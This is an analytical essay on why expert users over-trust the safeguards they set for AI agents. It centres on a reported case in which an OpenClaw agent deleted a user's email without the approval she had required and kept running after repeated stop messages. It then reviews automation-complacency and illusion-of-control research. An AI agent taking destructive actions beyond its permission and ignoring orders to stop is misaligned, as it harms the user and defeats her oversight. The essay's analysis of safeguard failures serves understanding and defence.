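# Expert users and misplaced trust in the agent safeguards they set themselves

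## An inbox deletion and the kinds of safeguard a user can set

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, such as running commands, editing files or deleting email. It usually takes a long series of steps that no person picks one by one. Users can set limits, or safeguards, on what their agents do. One user writes "ask me first" in the chat, while another configures the computer so that a certain command will not run. Some safeguards protect far better than others. Users who know agents well sometimes set explicit safeguards and then watch the agent less closely than those safeguards warrant. Their trust is misplaced if it exceeds the protection they actually have, given what they stand to lose. Not everyone who looks away from a running agent has misplaced trust, so any claim that a particular user does needs evidence.

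### The deletion of February 2026

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on AI systems that do things people did not intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine (a Mac mini, in her case) and takes instructions by instant message. It had worked well for weeks on a small test account she called a "toy inbox" before she tried it on her real one. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, this was her personal email, and the agent was already archiving old messages in other accounts when she added it. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to."

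The agent began deleting messages. Willison (2026) described on his weblog a screenshot of the chat that shows the agent's commands. One has the comment "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a keep list. At 6:00 in the evening Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" and killed the processes there.

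Accounts of the damage vary. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, whose summary is AI-generated, both report that hundreds of emails were deleted. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, told the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that the agent had deleted the Meta director's "entire inbox". Crawford's description goes further than the screenshot, in which at least one of the commands spared recent mail and the keep list.

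Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the replacement of an agent's long working history with a shorter summary, and that her instruction was lost in the process. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this diagnosis to her. She was less sure of it than most retellings suggest. When someone on X proposed that other instructions telling the agent to be proactive might be to blame, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand, but added, "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet" (quoted in Windows Central). Compaction and a leftover instruction could both have contributed. OpenClaw keeps the full history of a session on disk, so the log might settle the question, but the press coverage, including Krebs on Security (2026), relies on her posts.

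She called her own part in the deletion a "rookie mistake" and said she "got overconfident" because the workflow had worked on the toy inbox for weeks.

### How an agent can lose an instruction

An agent consists of a language model and a layer of ordinary software around it. The model produces text, and the software gives it the task, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, gives the example of fixing failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. Each request from the model is a tool call, and the result goes back to the model before it chooses the next one. A single job can chain dozens of tool calls.

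All the information the model has about its task at a given step is in its context window, the text it can process at once, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). The window holds the user's instructions, the contents of every file or email the agent has opened, the output of its commands and its own earlier replies. No part of the window is reserved for instructions, so they share the limited space with the material they are supposed to govern.

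A large inbox can quickly fill an agent's context window. One command in Yue's screenshot fetched messages 20 at a time. If the agent reads them in full and each takes roughly 500 tokens, a batch uses 10,000 tokens. Even a window of one million tokens, which Anthropic offers on many of its current models, would be full after 2,000 emails, and many people have more than that. Yue's condition was seven words long, a tiny fraction of the text.

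When the window is nearly full, the software compacts the conversation by default. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, it condenses the older turns into a summary and keeps the recent ones word for word. A limit that the user stated at the start is by then among the oldest turns, so it gets condensed. Anthropic warns that the summary in its own agent keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may drop detailed instructions from early on. A summary could therefore preserve "clean up this inbox" and lose "but wait for me". Researchers have since tested how often something like this happens.

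If Yue's diagnosis is right, the weeks of testing could not have revealed the problem. A small inbox never fills the context window, so the agent never compacts its context and the instruction stays in view. The tests gave her good evidence that the agent obeyed an instruction it could read, but no evidence about what it would do once the instruction was gone. Nothing on the screen showed when that happened.

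The loop also makes it hard to stop an agent by talking to it, because a typed message reaches the model only when the model next reads its context. According to Anthropic's guide, pressing the Escape key cancels the running tool call at once, while a typed correction waits until the current calls finish. OpenClaw works similarly, except that its software watches for certain phrases and aborts the run when one arrives as a message by itself. Tom's Hardware reports that readers later told Yue that a plain "stop" was one of these phrases. Her longer, more emphatic messages apparently were not. The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now contains all three orders she sent ("do not do that", "stop don't do anything" and "stop openclaw"), which suggests that the developers added them because of her.

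### What each safeguard depends on

The safeguards a user can set fall into two broad classes. A written instruction states a limit in ordinary language and works only if the model reads and follows it. An enforced rule is applied by software outside the model and holds whatever the model produces. Most safeguards clearly belong to one class, but a couple are hard to classify.

**A sentence in the chat** is the weakest safeguard. Only the model applies it, and it fails if compaction removes it, another instruction conflicts with it, or the model does not comply. Outside text can also override it, as when an email contains planted commands, an attack known as prompt injection. In an earlier version of their security guide, OpenClaw's developers described guardrails in the system prompt, the standing text that opens every session, as "soft guidance only", and a sentence typed into the chat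 is no stronger.

**An instruction file** holds the same kind of text in a more durable place. Claude Code loads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and OpenClaw has a memory file that survives compaction. An instruction stored this way usually survives compaction, but the model may still not follow it. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes such files as "context, not enforced configuration", advises users to keep each under 200 lines because longer ones reduce adherence, and warns that if two rules conflict the model may pick one arbitrarily. A file that applies only to one folder loads when the agent opens something in that folder, but compaction summarizes it away, and it doesn't reload until the agent returns there. After the deletion, Yue's agent produced an apology and announced that it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory, but this was another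 written instruction, telling it to show the plan, get explicit approval, and then execute.

**An approval prompt** pauses the agent and asks the user to allow or deny one action. It fails when the user approves without reading, and it does nothing if the user has switched it off or never switched it on. Under the opposite setting, auto-approve, actions run without a prompt. OpenClaw's earlier guide described auto-approve as the default for commands on a machine with a single trusted user, and called it "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". The current index page, OpenClaw's *Security*, describes the defaults as conservative, but its examples concern network exposure and who may message the agent, so they don't show whether commands still run without a prompt.

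Yue's "confirm before acting" asked for the same behavior as an approval prompt, but it relied on the model to pause, and no software stopped the agent if the model went ahead. A user could easily confuse the two, and for weeks they would have produced the same experience. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* makes the difference explicit for Claude Code, noting that users cannot change how often the agent has to ask by telling it so in chat and have to use the program's own controls.

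**A standing rule** is set in advance for a kind of action, with the value allow, ask or never. The surrounding software compares each tool call with the rule before anything runs. Anthropic says that instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the software allows. A "never" rule survives compaction because it is stored outside the context window. Its weakness is that it matches the wording of a command, not its purpose. Anthropic points out that a rule requiring approval for anything beginning with "git push" (the command that sends code to a shared repository) misses the same push if the agent puts an option between the two words. An "allow" rule can also let through a harmless-looking command with a destructive argument. A rule is therefore reliable for exactly what it covers, but the user has to foresee what it should cover.

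**A second model** can review the agent's actions in place of the user. Claude Code calls this auto mode, and recent versions normally start interactive sessions in it. The reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, blocks actions that it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Unlike a pattern, it can take the user's intent into account. For example, it does not treat a request to "clean up the repo" as permission to overwrite the repository's history, but it does accept a request for that specific action. It can also make mistakes, and its information is incomplete because it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the output of those commands.

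The reviewer still has part of the problem it might seem to solve. If the user says in chat "don't push until I review", the reviewer will block a push. But Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* adds that compaction can remove the message and the limit with it, and recommends an "ask" or "never" rule for any limit that must last. The reviewer is a second model that runs outside the first, so in that sense it enforces limits, but some of those limits are only text that can disappear.

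**A sandbox or a restricted credential** changes what the agent can reach. A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which the operating system blocks access to outside files or networks. A restricted credential is a login with limited powers. If it can read mail but not delete it, for instance, the mail server blocks any deletion attempted with that login. Neither safeguard depends on the model reading anything or the user paying attention. They fail when the user sets the limits too loosely or doesn't turn them on; sandboxing was opt-in in OpenClaw's earlier guide. A sandbox around the Mac mini would have protected the files on it, but not Yue's email if the agent still had a login that could delete mail. Undo features have a similar gap. Claude Code can restore files it has edited, but it can't undo changes on remote systems, and a mailbox is usually on one. A user can build the same inbox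 rule in any of these forms, with quite different results.

### Experts, trust and reliance

Much of the attention to the case came from Yue's job title. Her post drew close to 10 million views, and Crawford said in Barcelona that if Meta's head of AI safety was having problems, everyone should be asking how to delegate to agents safely. This assumes that her kind of expertise should protect against this kind of mistake, which it may not. There are at least three kinds of expertise: domain skill, such as that of a database administrator who sets an agent to work on databases; long experience with agents; and professional knowledge of how AI fails. Yue plainly had the third. She had some weeks of experience with this particular workflow, and domain skill hardly mattered, since anyone can recognize an email they wanted to keep.

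Trust is the belief that an agent or a safeguard will work, and reliance is acting as if it will. They often go together, but a user with a deadline tonight may rely on an agent they distrust, and a user who trusts an agent fully may still check its work. Logs and settings record reliance, but trust has to be inferred or learned by asking the user. Yue's move to the real inbox showed her reliance, and her word "overconfident" showed her trust.

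Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its actual failure rate and the stakes warrant. A user who leaves an agent running without looking at its commands may be complacent. Automation bias means relying on the system's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. A user who does look at the commands shows this bias if they accept the agent's report that it removed only newsletters and don't open the trash folder to check.

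Tom's Hardware attributed Yue's mistake to complacency, but that explanation fits less well than it seems to. She saw what the agent was doing as it happened, objected within a minute of asking, and recognized the deletions as overreach, meaning action beyond what the task called for. The limit she had set failed, and then so did her means of stopping the agent. If she relied too much on anything, it was on the sentence that set the limit, and perhaps on her ability to intervene by phone. One self-reported incident cannot show how common such reliance is among expert users, or whether most of them are making a mistake at all.

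There are four competing explanations for why expert users watch an agent less once they have given it rules. The first is that attention lapses when automation is reliable, because watching feels like wasted effort after weeks without an error. The second is that writing a rule creates an illusion of control, the belief that one has more influence over an outcome than one does. The third is that the interface can show a written instruction in a form that users mistake for an enforced limit. The fourth is that most of this trust is sensible delegation, in which experienced users hand over about as much as the agent's record and the harm an error could do justify, although this occasionally results in a deleted inbox.

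## The view that reliable automation dulls attention

The idea that attention lapses under reliable automation comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and is decades older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants, is its classic statement. Bainbridge pointed out that a designer who automates a process because human operators are unreliable still needs those operators to check that the automation is working and to take over when it isn't, and automation makes them worse at both tasks.

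Taking over from automation gets harder because skill fades without use. A practised operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but after a long spell of only watching, the same person may overshoot and set it swinging around the target. They also don't have a good sense of what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do this.

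Reliable automation is harder to monitor because so little happens. Bainbridge cited vigilance research from 1950 for the claim that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a nearly eventless display for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need alarms, but someone must notice when an alarm is broken, and she expected operators to do this badly once the system had run acceptably for a long time. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because they can copy down figures without taking them in. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

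She also wanted automation to "fail obviously", since a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is beyond control. An agent that has lost an instruction doesn't fail obviously, because it keeps working, often quite well. A practitioner's blog post, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies Bainbridge's argument to office work in which agents act and a human watches, and much of the argument holds there. But her paper is an argument with very little data of its own. The half-hour limit also applies to watching one quiet display, and a user who has gone off to do something else may not have the same problem.

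### Experiments on missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a flight simulation on a personal computer. Over four 30-minute sessions, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The researchers measured how well participants noticed the malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than participants with the changing one.

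The comparison was between steady and changing reliability, which is not quite the same as good versus bad automation. Attention seems to have dulled because the routine behaved the same way all the time. The effect also appeared only when participants had other tasks to do. When they had only to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Over half an hour, at least, divided attention explains the lapse better than boredom does. People using an agent normally have divided attention too, since the point of handing over a task is usually to get on with another one.

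A second experiment distinguished omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not flag it, from commission errors, in which they follow a wrong prompt, either without checking it or despite contrary information. Skitka published the experiment with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, and described the set-up in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. They had 80 students fly eight short simulated flights, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Across the flights, 100 events called for a button press. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were. The aid did not announce six of the events and gave a wrong prompt on six others.

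Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (about 41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct reading was on the screen.

They did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. It correctly announced 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%. Their reliance on the aid thus exceeded their trust in it. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission and 0.66 for commission.

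Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap between the aided and unaided students should raise alarm about cockpit design. That seems right for the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, though, the aided students responded correctly to about 89 and the unaided students to about 84. The aid led to a few new errors but prevented more, so whether it made things worse overall depends on how serious the new errors were.

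Skitka also tested whether commission errors come from a preference for the computer or from a failure to look elsewhere. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing, and told them how reliable each source was. They mostly followed the more reliable source and did not favor the computer overall. Since people weighed the evidence sensibly when they had both readings, the errors in the simulator probably arose because participants hadn't looked elsewhere.

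### How a clean record can reinforce itself

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combined these findings into one model centred on attention. In this model, a person has several tasks, one of them handled by automation, and attends to those that visibly need it. If the automation has a good record, its task seems able to wait, so the person checks its work less often or less carefully. Usually the automation is right anyway and nothing bad happens. The person takes this as a sign that the checking was unnecessary, and checks even less the next time. Some researchers call this "learned carelessness".

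Better automation makes the loop stronger. Suppose an agent oversteps its limits at random, on average once in 20 runs. A user who stops checking has about even odds of getting through 14 runs before anything goes wrong. If the agent oversteps once in 200 runs, the user has the same odds of getting through about 138 runs, which could be months of daily use. During that time, the user gets the same feedback as someone whose agent never oversteps.

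A visible failure, by contrast, lowers trust and makes people check again. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested the effects of both reliability and failure with 88 engineering students. The students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults and carried out repairs once they confirmed its diagnosis. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's earlier report of the same experiment, *Misuse of automation*, states that the researchers had warned all the students to cross-check each diagnosis before confirming it. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. Half the students had also seen it get a diagnosis wrong at the start.

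Of the 44 students who had seen an early failure, 2 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't. Trust ratings fell sharply after a failure, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one.

The effect of a clean record was much less clear. Among students who had never seen a failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20. The difference is not statistically significant, and it is in the opposite direction from the model's prediction. Their trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, but their checking did not change significantly from block to block. On average, they opened about 92% of the readings they needed.

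This is a weakness because the claim that people check less as the clean record grows matters most for a user whose agent has run without problems for weeks. A defender of the model could reply that two hours is too short to show the effect, or that paid students who have just had a warning are unusually careful. Groups of 22 could also miss a moderate effect. Still, there is better evidence that one failure restores vigilance than that each further success erodes it.

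Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the same experiment, 6 had skipped some of the necessary readings. Another 4 had opened every reading but could not correctly recall what they had seen, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a much lower one. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. A log showing that a user opened an agent's list of proposed deletions is therefore weak evidence that the user checked it.

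### Warnings, training and exposure to failure

Telling people to check an automated aid does little to reduce their errors. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew the simulator alone or in pairs. She told one group that they could verify the aid's prompts and a second group that they must. A third group also got an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every prompt. Neither the order to verify, the label, nor the presence of a second person made a significant difference. Explaining the errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. The published version by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reports a reduction only in commission errors.

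The split makes some sense, because a wrong prompt at least gives the person a chance to remember the lesson, while a missing prompt gives them nothing to react to.

Letting people experience a failure works better, within limits. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students on an earlier version of the life-support simulation and excluded one who ignored the instructions. They told all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it silently missed two of ten faults during training, and the experimenter made sure they knew. In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. The students who had experienced misses also checked more of the system while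 everything seemed fine, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14 for the others.

When the aid missed another fault shortly afterwards, the gap had almost vanished, at 22% against 18%. The warned group had apparently learned from one real miss what the others had learned in training. Both groups now knew that the aid could miss faults, but when it finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students followed it, with no difference between the groups.

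Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". These experiments are consistent with that if it means no training eliminates the bias, but it would be too strong to say that nothing helps. An explanation cut one kind of error by a third, and a rehearsed failure cut the other kind by much more, although in a very small sample. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising the failure rate of a system in service, because operators would stop trusting it. Staging the failures in training mostly avoids that problem.

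Few agent users do anything similar. Yue did nearly the opposite, spending weeks with a toy inbox in which the suspected failure could not occur. To get the benefit that Bahner and colleagues found, a user would have to make the agent lose the instruction on purpose, with nothing valuable at stake, and watch it go ahead without asking. Even then, the result suggests that the user would become wary of that failure but might stay relaxed about others, such as an agent that asks for approval but describes the action wrongly.

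### An agent with a rule attached

Suppose a user tells an agent to ask before deleting anything, and then runs it every day for six weeks. At first they read its commands, but the agent asks when it should, the commands never reveal a problem, and the user has other work, so they start skimming and eventually stop reading. By the sixth week they are relying almost entirely on the agent to ask. If the rule failed, the only immediate sign would be the absence of a question, which is also what the user sees when the agent has nothing to delete. A user who assumes there is nothing to delete when the agent is deleting without asking has made an omission error, the kind that Skitka's training did not reduce.

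Yue described this self-reinforcing loop as a user in her remark about overconfidence. But lapsed attention does not explain the deletion itself, because she noticed it while it was happening.

The laboratory results also may not apply directly to safeguards that users set themselves. Skitka's aid was wrong on 12 of 100 events in little more than an hour, and the experimenters knew which responses were errors. A user's safeguard might fail once a year, or never. A drop in monitoring therefore does not by itself show complacency, because a user who checks less after a long period without failures may be responding sensibly to the evidence.

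One testable prediction of the attention account is that it shouldn't matter who wrote the rule. The model includes the automation's record, the competing tasks and the consequences of past lapses, but not authorship. Given the same workload and the same number of weeks without a problem, attention should decline as much in users whose administrator set the rule as in users who wrote the same rule themselves.

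If this view is right, experts' attention should also lapse. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and reported that simple practice does not overcome it. Studies of pilots and other professionals are a harder test of this. On this view, each kind of expertise has a weakness. Domain skill fades in people who have stopped doing the work themselves. Long experience with agents may consist mostly of runs without failures. Professional knowledge of how AI fails resembles the warnings given to the students, which had little effect until they saw a failure for themselves.

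*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, who had every reason to know the limits of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. He was Tesla's president when he tested it on the road in 2016. "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits", he wrote, because he was busy with emails and calls. He added that this was not a recommended use. This is one anecdote, but it includes both factors in the model, a system that had been working smoothly and other tasks to attend to.

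The account also predicts that monitoring should decline over days or weeks as the agent completes more runs without violations, recover after a visible violation, and decline less in users who have nothing else to do. If users instead relaxed as soon as they had written the rule, before the agent had any record of keeping it, the automation's reliability could not be the cause.

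## The view that writing the rules gives a false sense of control

On the second account, just writing a rule is enough to make users relax, because it makes them feel more in control than they are. The idea comes from research on the illusion of control, most of it about gambling.

### Lottery tickets and elevator buttons

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion of control in a 1975 paper that reported six studies. Clark and Wohl (2021) describe the best known of them in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*. Langer offered office workers $1 lottery tickets printed as cards with pictures of football players. She let 27 people choose their card and gave each of 26 others a card that matched one a chooser had picked. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. The choosers asked for $8.67 on average and the others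 for $1.96, although choosing a card did not change the odds.

In another study, some people learned their three lottery numbers over successive days, while others learned all three on the day they bought the ticket. Langer then offered to swap each ticket for one in another lottery with obviously better odds. Of the people who learned their numbers over several days, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the rest. Many in the first group apparently turned down the better odds because they had become involved with the ticket they had.

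Thompson (1999), in *Illusions of Control*, proposed an explanation that applies beyond lotteries. People estimate their control with a shortcut, which she called the control heuristic. They consider whether they intended the outcome and whether they can see a connection between their action and the outcome. The "close door" button in an elevator shows how this can go wrong. According to Don Moore's blog post *Illusions of Control*, the vast majority of building managers and elevator programmers have deactivated it. A rider who presses a deactivated button still wants the door to close and sees it close a few seconds later, so both of Thompson's cues are present even though the button did nothing.

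The shortcut usually works, since most buttons do something. Thompson thought it was most likely to mislead people when they are personally involved, the setting is familiar, they know in advance which outcome they want, and they are focused on succeeding.

### Doubts about the lottery result

Langer's ticket experiment has not replicated well. A 2015 post on a statistics blog, *the illusion of the illusion of control*, quotes a 1995 paper by Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber, who tried to reproduce her finding and a related one in four experiments and failed each time.

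A high asking price is also poor evidence of what people believe about their odds. Bar-Hillel and Neter gave students lottery tickets and offered them a small payment to swap their ticket for another. Fewer than half agreed, whereas more than 90% agreed to swap a pen for another pen on the same terms. Further controls ruled out the possibility that the students overrated their own ticket's chances. They seem to have wanted to avoid the regret they would feel if they gave up a ticket and it won.

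The most thorough challenge comes from Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), who ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants to test whether choice alone causes an illusion of control. In one experiment, participants could bet part of a 50-cent bonus on one of six numbers. When all six had the same chance of winning, participants bet 18 cents on average whether they chose their number or received one at random. When some numbers had better odds, so that choosing gave real control, those who chose bet 25 cents and the others bet 20.

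In four experiments, people who picked a box rated it slightly more likely to contain a prize than people who were given one. Two follow-ups suggest that people with a choice picked boxes they already thought had better chances. Before choosing or receiving a box, 33% of participants in one follow-up and 26% in the other believed that some boxes had better chances, although the researchers had told them that the chances were equal.

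Users who already believe that an agent will obey an instruction in the chat are presumably more likely to write one and add no other safeguard. A survey might then find that people who write rules trust them more than other people do, even if writing the rules had no effect on anyone's trust.

Clark and Wohl accept that choosing changes very little, but reply that Langer treated choice as only one of several sources of the illusion of control. Klusowski and colleagues did not test the others, such as involvement and familiarity, and say these might still cause it. This matters here because a user who writes a rule does much more than pick one of several identical options. But it also means that the most famous experiment on the illusion gives this account little support.

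### Privacy settings and adjustable forecasts

Two other sets of experiments resemble agent safeguards more closely, because the participants had some real control. In the first, on privacy, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013), in *Misplaced Confidences*, asked 132 students to fill in a profile for a planned campus networking site. The students could skip any of its 40 questions. The researchers told about half the students that the site would publish their profile, and the rest that it would publish a random half of the profiles. The second group had less control over whether their answers appeared, but also less risk, because each profile had only a 50% chance of being published. They answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group.

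The second group might simply have made less effort, because a profile that may never appear is less worth filling in. Brandimarte and colleagues checked for this in the answers to the open-ended questions and found no significant difference in how much the two groups wrote.

Another of their experiments added control instead of removing it. They asked 134 students ten yes-or-no questions about behavior such as stealing and drug use, for publication without names. For one group, answering a question automatically gave permission to publish the answer. The other groups had to tick a box to give permission, once for all their answers or separately for each one. Compared with the first group, the share of questions that students both answered and released was about 25 percentage points higher with the single box and 36 points higher with separate boxes. One group with the single box could also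 release their gender, age and country of birth, which makes a person much easier to identify. Everyone in that group agreed to release all three.

The boxes added little protection, since students in the first group could keep an answer private by skipping the question, but they made the control visible. Brandimarte and colleagues argue that people focus on the release of information, which they control, and neglect what others might do with it afterwards. In a third experiment, with 200 students, they told some participants that faculty would also be able to see the site. This made students more reluctant to answer, but the effect was smaller when publication was certain. That fits the explanation, although the difference was only just statistically significant.

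If the same thing happens with agents, a rule might make users less careful about actions it doesn't cover. Someone who has told an agent to ask before deleting email may stop worrying about what it forwards, or to whom. The experiments don't show that this would be a mistake because, as Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge, there is no objective standard for how much the students should have disclosed. They found that disclosure rose with a feature that barely affected the risk.

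The second set of experiments, from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), is about reliance on software. Participants predicted how high-school students had ranked on a math test, with a bonus for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first experiment, with 288 participants, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked, 73% did.

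The amount of control made little difference to whether people chose the model. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose it when they couldn't change it, compared with 71% when they could change it by up to 5 or 10 percentiles and 68% when the limit was 2. A change of 2 percentiles can correct little of an average error of 17.5. Even so, participants who chose the model under that limit used only 1.33 of their 2 percentiles on average.

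In these two experiments, the researchers found no notable differences in confidence between the groups, so the option to adjust the model increased reliance on it without clearly increasing trust. But in a third experiment, with 818 people, participants who could adjust the model in the first round had more confidence in it, relative to their own judgment, than those who could not. For the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model without any adjustments, compared with 12% of the others. Having some control at the start apparently made people more willing to go without it later. However, the comparison group made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they hadn't seen how inaccurate their forecasts would be, which may explain part of the gap.

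The model forecast better than the participants did, so those who relied on it made smaller errors and earned more, and their reliance was not over-trust. Dietvorst and colleagues present adjustability as a way to overcome people's reluctance to use good algorithms. Their results support the account of agent safeguards in one respect, by showing that a small amount of control can increase reliance as much as a larger amount. Whether the extra reliance does harm depends on how good the system is.

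The participants also controlled the forecasts as they went along, by looking at a forecast and changing it. This is more like answering an approval prompt than writing a rule in advance and leaving it to run. None of the experiments asked participants to set a rule and then decide how closely to watch.

### From writing a rule to trusting it

Suppose a user gives an agent the rule "ask me before you delete anything." The user knows what outcome they want and chooses words intended to bring it about. This supplies Thompson's first cue, intention, along with involvement and knowledge of the desired result. A user who spends an evening on a long instruction file is even more involved. But agents tend to follow long files less reliably, so the extra work could make the user feel more in control while reducing their actual control.

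The agent then replies that it understands and will ask first. Because the reply comes immediately and repeats the rule, typing the rule seems to have had an effect. The reply is good evidence that the instruction was in the model's context window at that moment, but much weaker evidence about what the agent will do 2,000 emails later. Slot machines once had a "stopper" button that let players brake the reels. Clark and Wohl note that the machine had already determined the result when the reels were spun, yet many gamblers felt that pressing the button had caused a win. An agent's reply is more informative than the reels stopping, but it also feels like an effect of the user's action.

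In the early runs after that, the agent asks before deleting or finds nothing to delete, so the user repeatedly sees the desired outcome follow the rule. Early successes may add more to the sense of control than later ones. *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* lists five experiments that varied the order of about 30 successes and failures. In four of them, people inferred the most control when the successes came first, and in the other, when the successes came last.

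Some of those good runs would have happened without the rule. Suppose an agent with no instructions deletes something it shouldn't in one run out of 50. A user who adds a useless rule still has about a two-thirds chance of seeing 20 clean runs in a row. The user can easily credit the rule for all 20, because no second agent is running without it for comparison. Clark and Wohl report that illusions of this kind grow when people act often and good outcomes are common, and a mostly well-behaved agent produces good outcomes nearly every time.

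The feeling of control can also remove the discomfort that would otherwise make a person check. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Patients with a dial that supposedly reduced the carbon dioxide felt less anxious and had fewer panic symptoms, although the dial did nothing. A user who was nervous about giving an agent access to their inbox might get similar relief from writing a rule, whether or not the rule works.

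Yue's case fits parts of this sequence, but it doesn't support this account more than the attention account. She attributed her overconfidence to the good results and didn't mention having written the rule.

### When the control is partly real

A user who writes an instruction does influence the agent, whereas a lottery player has no influence over the draw. Models follow many of the instructions they read, and an agent told to ask before deleting will probably ask more often than one told nothing. Clark and Wohl make a similar distinction within gambling. Poker players and sports bettors often overestimate their skill, but since skill does affect their results, the error is not "categorically 'illusory'". An agent user who trusts an instruction too much would likewise be overestimating a real influence.

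People who only slightly overestimate their control can still be badly unprepared for failures. Suppose a written instruction fails in one run out of 100, but its author behaves as if it failed in one out of 1,000, assuming 99.9% control instead of 99%. Over 300 runs, the author is prepared for a 26% chance of at least one failure, when the real chance is 95%.

People do not necessarily overestimate their control when some of it is real. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, pointed out that earlier studies had concentrated on situations with little or no control, where the only possible error is to overestimate. They proposed that people make imperfect estimates, which are too high when control is low and too low when it is high. Collins (2016), in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes one of their experiments, which varied how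 often mouse clicks worked. People overestimated their control when the clicks worked 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it at 85%, and judged it accurately at 100%. These results suggest that people who write an instruction that works most of the time will trust it too little.

The evidence for this objection needs some care because other researchers have accused Gino of falsifying data in several other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a site where her collaborators report who handled the data in their joint work, Moore states that Gino handled all the data files for this paper and that he never had access to the raw data. He adds that a direct replication of the second of its three studies largely reproduced the original result. Even without the paper, it is plausible that estimates err in both directions, since an estimate near the top of a scale has more room to be too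 low than too high.

A defender of the illusion account could reply that a user's control over an agent varies. It may be high in a short session and close to zero once compaction has removed the instruction. A user who learned what to expect from short sessions would overestimate their control in a long one. Gino and colleagues would also expect users to overestimate their control in that case, because their actual control is low.

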